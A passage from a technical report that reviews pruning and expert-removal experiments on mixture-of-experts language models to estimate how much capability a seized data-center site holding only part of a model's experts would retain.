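In any one layer, about 72% of tokens keep three, four or five of their eight picks. The first pick, which usually carries the most weight, is present half the time. The router has to go down to about rank 16 on average to find eight experts that are present. A token passes through 58 such layers, so practically no token keeps all its picks through the whole model.

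These figures assume that the router receives a correct residual stream, which is true only in the first expert layer. In later layers, errors in the router's input change its scores. When Wang, Gu and colleagues compared merged models with the specialised models they were made from, between 26% and 54% of the expert selections differed. In 78% to 97% of those cases, the altered router input was enough to change the selection, while the altered router weights alone were not. A fragment's router keeps its original weights, but its inputs would also be altered.

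Suppose the experts' outputs are all equally long, equally weighted and unrelated. Four of the eight terms are correct and four are irrelevant, so the routed sum has a cosine of 0.5 with the correct one. Omitting the four irrelevant terms would give 0.71, the same as for a slice. Substitution therefore improves the direction of the sum only if a substitute resembles the expert it replaces.

Even so, the layer's total update is closer to the correct one than a slice's is, because everything in the layer except the routed experts is complete. If attention, the shared expert and the routed experts contribute equally long and unrelated vectors, the total has a cosine of $(1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.83$ with the correct update. Replacing 0.71 with 0.83 in the crude formula above gives a final cosine of about 0.45 after 58 layers, compared with 0.23 for the slice. The actual sizes of the three contributions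 vary by model and by layer, and a model without a shared expert has one fewer complete part to offset the error.

### How alike the experts are

In *HDA-MoE*, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the selected experts with a candidate that had just missed selection, keeping the candidate's own weight. They compared the new weighted sum with the original in four models: Mixtral, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen2 and Qwen3.5. The average cosine between the two sums was 0.949 when the replaced expert was not the first pick. Replacing the first pick changed the sum more.

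A cosine of 0.949 is possible even if the experts' outputs are unrelated, so it doesn't show that the experts are nearly interchangeable. If a replaced expert accounts for a fraction $f$ of the squared length of the sum, and an unrelated vector of the same length takes its place, the cosine is $1 - f$. Replacing an expert that contributed 5% would therefore give 0.95. The measurement also covers only one swap at a time, with a substitute ranked just below the cutoff. Losing half of the experts means about four swaps per layer, with substitutes from as far down as rank 16, and the top-ranked expert is lost half the time.

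In DeepSeekMoE, OLMoE and Qwen3, Wang, Gu and colleagues computed the cosine between the output of each expert that left a token's selection and the output of each that entered it. Even the most similar pair had an average cosine of only 0.04 to 0.10, close to unrelated. The complete sums for the old and new selections still had cosines of 0.90 to 0.98. Much of that similarity probably comes from the experts the two selections shared. Random selections with the same overlap and the same set of weights reached 0.75 to 0.86, although in these the weights could fall on different experts. The real router did better than random choice, but the similarity of the sums didn't depend on finding a close copy of the missing expert in either case.

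On this evidence, the routed sum of an expert subset should be badly wrong, perhaps not far from the 0.5 calculated for unrelated experts. But Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 kept about 91% of its corrected MMLU score with every second expert masked, which is better than that error suggests. The intact attention and shared expert may account for much of this. The router's ranking probably matters too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BuddyMoE*, filled the gaps in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with random experts instead of well-ranked ones. With half the experts available, the model's average on two ARC tests fell from 73.5% to 23%. V2-Lite is much smaller than V3, so the comparison is rough.

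Huang and colleagues also tested a router modified to favor experts on less busy hardware. In Qwen3.5, which like DeepSeek-V3 picks eight of 256 experts, perplexity rose by 11% in a setting where 94% of tokens kept their first-choice expert, and by 56% in one where 74% did. The model's GSM8K score stayed within 0.3 points of the original 74.8% in every setting. So a model may become much worse at predicting text before a benchmark score falls. At a site with half the experts, only about 50% of tokens would keep their first-choice expert, well below the range tested.

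### Uneven routing

Routers do not use all experts equally. Huang and colleagues show that in Qwen2 a few experts receive many of the tokens and most are rarely active. If the division is random, this does not change the averages above, because every set of eight experts has the same chance of ending up at one site, but it makes the result of any one division less predictable. If one site held experts that normally receive 60% of the picks, an average of 4.8 of the eight picks would survive there and 3.2 at the other site.

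Developers try to even out the load during training, usually by adding a penalty for unequal use. According to *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025), the standard penalty makes experts more redundant, mainly because many of them see similar tokens. A developer who uses this penalty to keep its chips busy would therefore also make half of the experts more useful to someone who seized only that half.

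How often the router uses an expert is a poor guide to how much damage its absence causes. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found a few experts in early layers that occasionally write extremely large values into the residual stream. Later attention heads rely on these values to form "attention sinks", tokens that absorb attention when a head has little else to attend to. Removing these experts disrupts attention throughout the later layers, even though every attention head remains intact.

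Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these super experts among its 6,144 experts. Removing them raised its perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9, while removing random experts made almost no difference. The super experts are number 68 in layer 1, number 92 in layer 2 and number 82 in layer 3, out of 128 per layer. If a developer gave the first 64 experts of each layer to one site and the last 64 to another, the second site would have all three. Splitting each layer into odd-numbered and even-numbered experts would also put all three at one site. Two fragments of the same size could therefore differ greatly in value.

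DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, has ten super experts by the same definition. Su and colleagues counted them among 15,677 experts, which equals 61 layers times 257, so the total seems to include the shared experts, which both sites would have. Removing all ten raised perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2, but the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that requires long chains of reasoning, fell from 79% to zero. This is likely in part because errors also spread along the text. When a model writes thousands of tokens, each new token depends on its earlier mistakes, whereas a perplexity test always supplies the correct preceding text.

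### Routers that choose groups first

DeepSeek-V3 divides its experts into eight groups of 32 and limits each token to four groups. The router scores each group by adding its two highest expert scores, keeps the four highest-scoring groups, and picks the eight highest-scoring experts within them. The effect of losing half the experts therefore depends on whether a site holds whole groups or part of every group.

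Suppose a site has four whole groups. If the router picked its four groups at random, the chance that all four would be at the site is one in 70, about four times the 0.35% chance when experts are picked individually. In 36 cases out of 70, the site would have exactly two of the four. Once the software masks the missing groups, only the site's four remain, so the router keeps all of them and can choose from every expert at the site.

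If the site has 16 experts from each of the eight groups, the router still narrows its choice to four groups, and so picks eight experts from the 64 that the site holds in those groups. This excludes the site's other 64 experts, including some with higher scores. The router may also choose different groups than it would in the full model, because a group's score drops when one of its two best experts is missing. DeepSeek introduced the group step to limit traffic between servers, so whoever runs the fragment could delete it from the code. A token could then use experts from more than four groups, which never happened in training.

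When Li and colleagues masked every second expert, each group lost half its members, so their result applies to the scattered arrangement. A developer who kept DeepSeek's layout, with one group per server, would more naturally place four whole groups at each site. That case appears to be untested.

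## Experiments that remove experts without regard to their importance

When the link between two sites goes down, the experts missing from a fragment depend on where the developer stored them, not on how much they matter. Engineers trying to shrink mixture-of-experts models have run similar experiments. They usually test the whole model and drop the experts that seem least important (chosen removal). For comparison, many also remove experts by position or at random (arbitrary removal). Most of this work tests the model without training it further after the removal (one-shot removal). The arbitrary removals are the closest published tests of how an expert subset performs without further training.

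### DeepSeek-V3 with half its experts masked

Li and colleagues, who built ReviveMoE to keep Huawei's cloud service running after a chip fails, tested how many experts DeepSeek-V3 could lose before its answers got noticeably worse. They masked experts by number. Masking number 6, for example, stopped the router from picking expert 6 in any layer. They masked between 1/64 and 1/2 of the 256 numbers and left attention, the shared experts and the first three layers intact, so the model had the same parts as a site under expert parallelism.

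They chose which expert numbers to mask in two ways. The first spaced the numbers evenly, so masking half the experts removed every even-numbered one. The second, meant as a worst case, counted how often the router used each number on the benchmark being tested and masked the most used.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Full model | Every second expert masked | Retained score | Most-used half masked | Retained score |
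|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 91% | 58.4% | 56% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 82% | 11.1% | 17% |
| ARC Challenge | 25% | 64.7% | 54.8% | 75% | 52.4% | 69% |
| ARC Easy | 25% | 86.2% | 80.6% | 91% | 78.2% | 87% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 86.8% | 81.5% | 91% | 74.1% | 79% |
| RACE | 25% | 44.7% | 42.9% | 91% | 43.3% | 93% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 81.1% | 77.1% | 87% | 73.4% | 75% |
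| PIQA | 50% | 86.0% | 82.7% | 91% | 75.1% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA, version 1 | varies | 34.8% | 32.6% | – | 29.9% | – |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | varies | 50.4% | 47.6% | – | 46.1% | – |
| Average | | 68.3% | 63.1% | 87% | 54.2% | 68% |

HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande test common sense, RACE tests reading comprehension, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The average retained scores leave out TruthfulQA because it has no single chance-level score.

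Masking every second expert lowered the average score from 68.3% to 63.1%, and the average retained score was 87%. When the most-used half was masked instead, the average retained score was 68%, and the model could barely do arithmetic problems any more.

Masking the smaller fractions did little harm. With one expert in 16 masked at even spacing, the average was 67.8%, and with a quarter masked it was 64.1%. Between a quarter and a half, MMLU stayed at 79.1% and GSM8K fell only from 53.4% to 52.3%. Li and colleagues report only one evenly spaced mask for each fraction, so this plateau may depend on which experts those masks removed. The usage-based masks did more damage as the fraction grew, with GSM8K falling from 54.0% at one eighth to 31.8% at a quarter and 11.1% at a half.

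Li and colleagues' worst case is probably not the worst possible. They added up the counts for each expert number across all 58 layers before ranking them, although expert 17 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 17 in another. This evens out much of the difference between busy and idle experts. Masking the busiest experts in each layer separately could do more harm. But a site would rarely lose exactly those experts by accident, so the evenly spaced mask is the better guide to an ordinary division.

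Even that mask differs from a likely division. Engineers tend to place experts in numerical order, so a real site would more likely hold experts 0 to 127 than every second expert. In most models this makes no difference on average, but in DeepSeek-V3 it might, because experts 0 to 127 make up four whole expert groups. Keeping those groups whole would work better than keeping every second expert if experts in the same group learned to complement one another during training, and worse if they learned to cover the same subjects.

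The bigger gap is that none of the ten benchmarks involves programming, using a computer or reasoning at length, which are the main uses of current models. In nine of them, the model doesn't write anything, and the software takes whichever of the offered answers the model gives the highest probability. The tenth, GSM8K, requires a written solution, but a few lines are enough.

### Long answers, code and agent tasks

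In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested some of these abilities in DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated DeepSeek-V3. As a baseline for their own selection method, they kept a random 128 of the 256 routed experts in each layer.

| Benchmark | R1, full | R1, random half | Retained score | V3-0324, full | V3-0324, random half | Retained score |
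|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.1% | 8.3% | 11% | 55.7% | 1.3% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 6.7% | 10% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.3% | 21.0% | 33% | 48.5% | 11.4% | 23% |
| AgentBench-OS (tasks on a computer) | 40.5% | 7.6% | 19% | 33.3% | 18.8% | 56% |
| USMLE (medical licensing questions) | 92.7% | 57.7% | 48% | 87.5% | 53.5% | 46% |
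| FinanceIQ (finance examinations) | 82.1% | 0.0% | none | 64.2% | 53.7% | 73% |

The retained scores for USMLE and FinanceIQ assume four options per question. R1's zero on FinanceIQ is lower than guessing would give, so the pruned model evidently failed to produce answers that could be scored. Over all eight benchmarks, R1's average fell from 67.2% to 17.4% and V3-0324's from 54.1% to 21.8%. With a random quarter of the experts, the share one of four sites would hold, the averages were 3.3% for R1 and 3.5% for V3-0324.

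These results are far worse than those of Li and colleagues for nearly the same model and the same number of missing experts. Difficulty can explain at most part of the gap. Competition problems are much harder than GSM8K, but USMLE and MMLU both consist largely of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and V3-0324 kept about 46% of its ability on USMLE while DeepSeek-V3 kept 91% on MMLU. One likely reason is that the model had to write before answering on USMLE, so errors could build up. Removing experts generally hurt R1 more than V3-0324, and Dong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the model may keep its knowledge but lose its ability to produce long answers.

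The two experiments also removed experts differently. Dong and colleagues chose them at random, while Li and colleagues used one regular pattern, so some of the gap may be due to an unlucky draw. The table of results may also contain a copying error, because both models score exactly 34.95% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a random half of their experts. But the collapse appears in all three mathematics competitions and in programming, so it doesn't depend on that one figure.

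### Random and chosen removal on the same models

A seized site might do badly because it has too few experts or because it has the wrong ones. Comparing random with chosen removal helps separate these explanations. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on two smaller models: Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight large experts per layer and picks two, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60. It tests removing experts at random, by low usage, and by enumeration, which searches for the set whose removal changes each layer's output least on general text. The paper's own method groups experts by the kinds of text they handle well and keeps one from each group, along with some generalists.

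The table gives average scores on seven multiple-choice tests, with retained scores in brackets. Random guessing would average about 32%. The full models scored 75.5% (Mixtral) and 57.6% (Qwen1.5-MoE).

| Experts kept per layer | Random | By usage | Enumeration | Mosaic Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, 6 of 8 | 68.7% (84%) | 68.4% (84%) | 72.7% (94%) | 74.0% (96%) |
| Mixtral, 4 of 8 | 55.4% (54%) | 54.3% (51%) | 62.4% (70%) | 69.0% (85%) |
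| Qwen1.5-MoE, 50 of 60 | 52.3% (79%) | 42.7% (41%) | 55.1% (90%) | 59.1% (106%) |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, 40 of 60 | 36.4% (17%) | 41.6% (37%) | 38.6% (25%) | 55.7% (93%) |

Mixtral retained 54% of its score with a random half of its experts and 85% with a well-chosen half, so much of the loss with the random half came from having the wrong experts. Keeping the experts used most often was no better than keeping random ones.

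The Qwen figures are less reliable. With 40 random experts, the model scored 1.9% on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test on which random guessing would score about 50%. On MMLU, the full model scored 37.4%, but it scored 54.4% with ten random experts removed. Removing experts is very unlikely to have taught the model anything, so the scores probably reflect in part whether it gave its answers in the expected form.

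Hu and colleagues also tested mathematics and code, but without a random baseline. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide one for five models in *AIMER*. They kept all shared experts and did not retrain the models.

| Model | Routed experts removed at random | Retained score, eight tests with fixed options | GSM8K, full and reduced | Retained score | EvalPlus (programming), full and reduced | Retained score |
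|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 25% | 71% | 68.2%, 14.0% | 21% | 34.1%, 11.2% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25% | 53% | 61.0%, 8.1% | 13% | 54.9%, 0.0% | 0% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 50% | 64% | 82.9%, 42.0% | 51% | 86.7%, 22.0% | 25% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 50% | 58% | 66.1%, 17.7% | 27% | 51.2%, 10.2% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 17% | 92.3%, 8.5% | 9% | 87.1%, 1.0% | 1% |

All five models lost more of their ability to solve problems and write programs than of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions. This pattern, which also appeared in the DeepSeek models, makes multiple-choice tests a poor measure of what a site could do with its experts. OLMoE's performance barely fell when Engmann and colleagues removed experts from single early layers, but removing a quarter of the experts in every layer cut its GSM8K score by about four fifths.

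None of the five models did as well on GSM8K as DeepSeek-V3 with its even-numbered experts masked. DeepSeek-V3 is more than ten times as large as any of them, which may help. Its shared experts don't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has them and did badly after losing only a quarter of its routed experts.

Results also vary widely between studies of the same model. Yang, Tian and Song (2025), in *MoE Pathfinder*, removed a random half of the experts from the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, the version that Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used. It scored 31.1% on MMLU, where Hu and colleagues had measured 48.2%, and 1.9% on GSM8K, where Liu and colleagues had measured 17.7%. The original version did worse, with 25.4% on MMLU, about what guessing would score, and 1.1% on GSM8K. Test settings probably explain some of the difference. But with only eight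 experts per layer, the results must also depend on which four remain, and a host state would get only one random selection.

Qwen3's near-total collapse may not carry over to its successors. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed random neurons from inside the routed experts of six models, rather than whole experts. Losing a quarter of these neurons lowered Qwen3's score on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, by 9.2 points, while the newer Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 lost 4.7 and 3.9 points. GLM-4.7, another recent model, lost 9.1 points, so newer models are not always more robust.

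### Super experts and the luck of the draw

Super experts, the few experts whose extreme outputs create attention sinks, could be one reason the outcomes differ so much. Su and colleagues, who identified them, compared removing a model's super experts with removing the same number of experts at random, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Super experts removed | MMLU, full and reduced | Retained score | GSM8K, full and reduced | Retained score |
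|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.8%, 42.5% | 41% | 57.3%, 24.3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 55.0%, 41.8% | 56% | 37.8%, 9.8% | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 77.8%, 56.0% | 59% | 89.6%, 42.4% | 47% |

Removing the same number of experts at random changed almost nothing. Removing the three super experts from Qwen3 in its reasoning mode lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, from 88% to 1.4%. The model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

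The router strongly favours the super experts for the first token of a text, and this makes that token the attention sink. When Su and colleagues removed Qwen3's super experts, about 90% of the attention on that token disappeared in the later layers. They traced the effect to a single weight in each of the three super experts, and removing only those three weights also made the model repeat itself.

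A follow-up, *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026), suggests that models differ in how much they rely on the sink. When the sink token was hidden from the end of the prompt and from the answer, the log perplexity of the correct answer rose by 1.1 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which triples the perplexity, and by 40.6 in Qwen3, a complete breakdown. Hiding a random token had no effect. In the same work, Qwen3 used four experts per token instead of eight while processing a question, with no detectable loss in its answers. Qwen3 can therefore manage with fewer experts at that stage if they are the router's top choices, but a random half of the experts often leaves those out.

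The chance that a site has all of a model's super experts is easy to calculate. Suppose there are $s$ of them in different layers, and the developer gives each site a random half of every layer, drawn separately. Then

$$P(\text{a given site has all } s) = \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^s$$

With two sites, the chance that a given site has all of a model's super experts is 50% for Mixtral, which has one, 25% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two, and 12.5% for Qwen3, which has three. The chance that neither site has all three of Qwen3's is 75%. With four sites, the one half in the formula becomes one quarter, and the chance that a given site has all three falls to 1 in 64.

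This could explain some of the spread in the Mixtral results. Half of all random draws would remove Mixtral's super expert, and removing that expert alone lowers the MMLU score by more than half. Hu and colleagues' draw may have kept it and Yang and colleagues' draws may have removed it, but neither study lists the experts it removed.

Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which every site would have. The other five are routed: number 24 in layer 8, 190 in layer 12, 64 in layer 13, 202 in layer 14 and 64 in layer 33. If the developer randomly chose each layer's experts separately, a given site would have a 3.1% chance of holding all five. If it randomly chose one set of 128 expert numbers and used it in every layer, the two experts numbered 64 would always be at the same site, and the chance would rise to 6.1%. Splitting each layer's experts into first and second halves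 by number would put three of the five at one site and two at the other.

R1's five routed super experts all have even numbers. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, and Su and colleagues found that later training left the super experts unchanged in the models they compared. So when Li and colleagues masked the even-numbered experts in DeepSeek-V3, they probably removed all five, yet the model kept 91% of its MMLU score. The five shared super experts may be enough to maintain the sinks, or short tests may not reveal the damage. R1's performance in mathematics collapsed when Su and colleagues removed all ten super experts together, so their result doesn't show how much capability a site would lose if it lacked only the five routed ones.

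A developer could use this by finding the super experts, with software that Su and colleagues have released, and keeping them all at the home site. This would add negligible overhead, but it might not work for long. If the missing experts contribute only a few large values on the first token, the host state could perhaps set suitable values by hand or restore them with brief training. No experiment described here tests such a repair.

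Some newer models may also depend less on super experts. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned term in their attention that absorbs surplus attention, and LongCat-Flash's developers added a training penalty to suppress sinks and the extreme values behind them. In such models, losing a few particular experts should matter less, so the result for one site should depend less on which experts it happens to hold.

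## Experiments that choose which experts to keep

Removing chosen experts usually does much less harm than removing random ones, but engineers need the whole model to make the choice. They run the model on sample text, called calibration text, to measure what each expert contributes. A state that holds one site can't make this choice, because the developer has already decided which experts are there. The state might notice that the router keeps selecting a missing expert, but it couldn't obtain that expert.

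No half of the experts can do better than the best half, so choosing which experts to keep gives an approximate upper limit on what a site's experts can do without further training. A random half is very unlikely to come close to that limit. If one set of 128 of the 256 experts in a DeepSeek-V3 layer is the best for some task, a site with a random 128 would have 64 of that set on average, and usually between 56 and 72. The chance that it has 96 or more in a given layer is less than one in a trillion, and the model has 58 such layers.

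The limit is approximate because no selection method is guaranteed to find the best set of experts. It also applies to one task at a time, since a set that works almost perfectly for mathematics may do badly in medicine.

### REAP on the largest models

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced a selection method that later studies often use as a yardstick. It begins by running the full model on calibration text. Whenever the router picks an expert for a token, the software multiplies the router's weight for that expert by the length of the expert's output vector. The expert's score is the average of these products:

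$$s_i = \frac{1}{|X_i|}\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$$

where $X_i$ is the set of tokens for which the router picked expert $i$. REAP then deletes the lowest-scoring experts in every layer, and the router chooses among the rest.

The average covers only the tokens that an expert processed, so specialists aren't penalized for being rarely used. An expert that handles one token in 1,000 and contributes 5 each time outscores an expert that handles one token in ten and contributes 1 each time, even though the second expert contributes 20 times as much in total.

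The main alternative to deleting experts is merging them, which means averaging the weights of similar experts into one. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging takes away some of the router's control. Suppose the router gives experts $i$ and $j$ the weights $g_i$ and $g_j$ for some token, and let $r = g_i/(g_i+g_j)$ be expert $i$'s share. The share changes from token to token, but a merged expert contains the two in a fixed proportion $\alpha$. Its squared error on that token is

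$$(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert E_i - E_j\rVert^2$$

The average error from merging two experts is zero only if the router always mixes them in the same proportion or the experts are identical. Deleting expert $j$ causes an error only on tokens that would have used it, and the router can still weight every remaining expert separately. The derivation treats averaging two experts' weights as if it averaged their outputs, which isn't exactly true. The paper acknowledges that neither method is better in every case.

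The results on code fit the argument, but those on multiple-choice questions don't. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts eliminated, REAP averaged 54.1% on code, against 55.8% for the full model, while two merging methods averaged 39.7% and 36.4%. On multiple choice, the better merging method scored 54.2% and REAP 50.3%, against 72.1% for the full model. Merging requires the weights of the experts it eliminates, so someone who seized a site couldn't use it on the experts missing there.

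The largest models tested were Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 160 experts per layer, and Kimi-K2, which has 384 experts per layer and about a trillion weights in total. The code generation score in the table is the average over two sets of programming problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs that the model has to fix as an agent.

| Model | Experts removed by REAP | Code generation | SWE-bench Verified | Tool use | Multiple choice |
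|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 63.6% | 54.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% |
| | 25% | 62.4% | 54.0% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| | 50% | 61.9% | 52.2% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | None | 63.1% | 55.4% | 66.6% | 78.0% |
| | 25% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 77.3% |
| | 50% | 62.4% | 57.6% | 56.4% | 64.3% |

With half their experts removed, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2 generated code almost as well as with all of them. Their multiple-choice scores fell more. Guessing would score roughly a third on these tests, and of the score above that level, Qwen3-Coder kept about 86% and Kimi-K2 about 69%. Kimi-K2's score on multi-turn tool use also fell, from 35.5% to 16.4%.

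Random removal had the opposite effect in the experiments described earlier, hurting programming more than multiple choice. The calibration text probably explains the difference, because for the largest models it included programming exercises, tool calls and records of agents fixing software. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated with general web text instead, accuracy on code fell sharply, to zero for several of the smaller models. The scoring rule also mattered. Deleting the least-used half of the experts, regardless of the size of their outputs, left Qwen3-Coder scoring 1.0% on code generation and Kimi-K2 scoring 5.6%.

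### Half of DeepSeek-R1 for one subject

Dong and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1 could barely do competition mathematics with a random half of its experts, designed EASY-EP to choose which half to keep for one subject. They had the full model answer 25 questions from the subject, then used the text of both questions and answers to score the experts. Like REAP, EASY-EP multiplies the router's weight for an expert by the length of the expert's output vector. It adds up these products instead of averaging them, and gives more weight to tokens where the routed experts most change the direction of the residual stream.

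R1 averaged 66.6% over eight benchmarks with 128 of its 256 experts, chosen separately for each subject, compared with 67.2% for the full model. DeepSeek-V3-0324 averaged 54.1% with either the chosen half or all its experts. A well-chosen half can therefore retain nearly all of a model's measured ability in one subject. With a quarter of the experts, R1's average fell to 45.2% and V3-0324's to 49.2%.

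Outside the chosen subject, the same halves did much worse:

| R1's experts chosen for | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA (science) | AgentBench-OS | USMLE | FinanceIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 40.5% | 92.7% | 82.1% |
| Mathematics | 79.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 3.5% | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| Programming | 38.0% | 61.1% | 39.9% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Science | 64.6% | 53.6% | 70.1% | 4.2% | 75.9% | 57.5% |

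The model lost less on subjects related to the one its experts were chosen for. The half chosen for science kept most of R1's performance in mathematics and medicine, while the half chosen for programming lost about half of the AIME score. The half chosen for mathematics scored 46.4% on medical questions, against 57.7% for the random half, so choosing experts for one subject can harm another more than removing experts at random.

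However, experts are not strictly divided by subject. When Dong and colleagues removed only the experts that ranked in the top 128 for mathematics but not for programming or science, the AIME score fell from 77.1% to 67.3%, and programming was unharmed. Much of the model's mathematical ability evidently depends on experts that other subjects also use. When the model kept one half of its experts, chosen for all the subjects together, it averaged 61.5%, or 91% of the full model's score.

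Five examples were enough to identify over 90% of the top 128 experts for programming, but the examples have to suit the task. With only the half of its experts chosen using web pages from CommonCrawl, R1 scored zero on both AIME and LiveCodeBench, so choosing experts with unsuitable data can be worse than choosing them at random.

Smaller models also depend on the calibration text. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that replaces each removed expert with its average output. When they used general text to choose a quarter of the experts to remove, three models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5% to 65% of their GSM8K scores and at most 17% of their scores on code. When they used mathematical text to choose which half of OLMoE's experts to keep, and let the router pick replacements for the rest, the model kept 97%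 of its GSM8K score. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports similar results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. With half its experts kept on the basis of mathematical text, the model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, against 89.1% for the full model. With half kept on the basis of code, it scored 89.6% on the programming test HumanEval, against 93.3% for the full model.

*Less is MoE* (2026) compressed Qwen1.5-MoE by half using GSM8K itself as calibration text, but the models produced by several established methods still scored below 2% on GSM8K. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that public text resembling the original training data can often replace task-specific text when the aim is a general model. It recommends making raw web data more diverse before using it, and a lack of diversity may help explain why plain CommonCrawl did so badly for R1.

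*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) repeated the exercise with two recent models. With half its experts, chosen by REAP using mostly code as calibration text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 89.6% on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, compared with 89.0% for the full model. Its score on MBPP+, another programming test, fell from 77.2% to 72.8%, and its perplexity on general conversation rose from 5.2 to 12.0. Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 16.5 points on HumanEval+ when REAP chose the experts, but only 3.7 with a method based on the total weight that the router gives each expert. Even engineers who have the whole model therefore have to try several methods to find a good half.

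### Merging, absorbing and thinning experts

Some methods try to preserve part of what the removed experts did. *DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimiser to choose whether to delete an expert, merge its weights into others, or absorb it. Absorbing an expert deletes its weights but leaves its entry in the router. When the router picks an absorbed expert, a remaining expert processes the token instead, using some of the absorbed expert's routing weight. DPMA can also keep more experts in some layers than in others.

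The table gives average scores on eight multiple-choice tests, with retained scores in brackets. Random guessing would average 34.4%.

| Model | Full | Random half | Half, REAP | Half, DPMA | Quarter, DPMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 65.3% | 42.1% (25%) | 44.7% (33%) | 46.9% (40%) | 39.5% (17%) |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 65.8% | 48.5% (45%) | 54.4% (64%) | 56.4% (70%) | 49.1% (47%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72.0% | 37.1% (7%) | 61.4% (72%) | 65.8% (84%) | 51.5% (46%) |
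| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 62.4% | 48.7% (51%) | 53.5% (68%) | 55.5% (75%) | 44.8% (37%) |

Qwen3 benefited most from a good choice of experts, while OLMoE lost more than half of its ability with every method tested. All the tests are multiple choice and the calibration text was general, so the scores may overstate how well these models would write code or solve problems.

For OLMoE, the extra operations helped only a little. Averaged over five levels of removal, deletion alone scored 45.7%, and the two versions of full DPMA scored 47.4% and 48.0%. Absorption contributed more than merging. A seized site would have the router entries that absorption needs, but it couldn't run the missing experts. DPMA needs their outputs because it selects which expert should take over by comparing the outputs of all the experts in the full model.

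Irureta and colleagues also deleted random experts from OLMoE, leaving between 64 and 20 per layer, and then halved each reduced model with DPMA and with other methods. A state could halve its fragment in the same way to run it on fewer chips. DPMA increased perplexity by a smaller factor than the other methods over most of the range, though its lead narrowed as the number of experts fell. The published ratios compare perplexity only before and after the halving, so they do not measure how well a 20-expert OLMoE works.

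*TENP* (He, Zhu and Xiong, 2026) keeps every expert but shrinks the less important ones by removing neurons, and leaves more weights in the later layers. With 60% of the routed experts' weights, DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 52.0% on five tests, compared with 53.0% for the full model and 46.2% for EASY-EP at the same size. With 30% of the weights, TENP scored 39.7% and EASY-EP 15.3%. *TENP* attributes the difference to routing. After whole experts were deleted, the router picked some of the remaining ones less often, even though there were fewer to choose from. Under TENP, it picked each expert about as often as in the full model.

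However, keeping every expert available is not enough to preserve the model's performance. With the same layout but with both the experts and the neurons picked at random, DeepSeek-V2-Lite averaged 19.9% on four of the tests, compared with 16.5% when whole experts were removed at random and 56.0% for the complete model. A tensor-parallel slice of a mixture-of-experts model would also contain only some of each expert's neurons, not selected for their importance.

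The choice mattered less for Qwen3-Next-80B, a newer and larger model. The complete model averaged 88.6% on the five tests. With 60% of its routed expert weights, it averaged 87.5% under TENP, 87.1% under EASY-EP and 78.3% with random experts.

### Mixtral on easy and hard tests

Mixtral-8x7B has only eight experts per layer, so the loss from each removal is easy to follow. In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a small add-on to the router, equal to 0.002% of the model's weights. They then removed the experts whose entries in the router had changed least, and discarded the add-on. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

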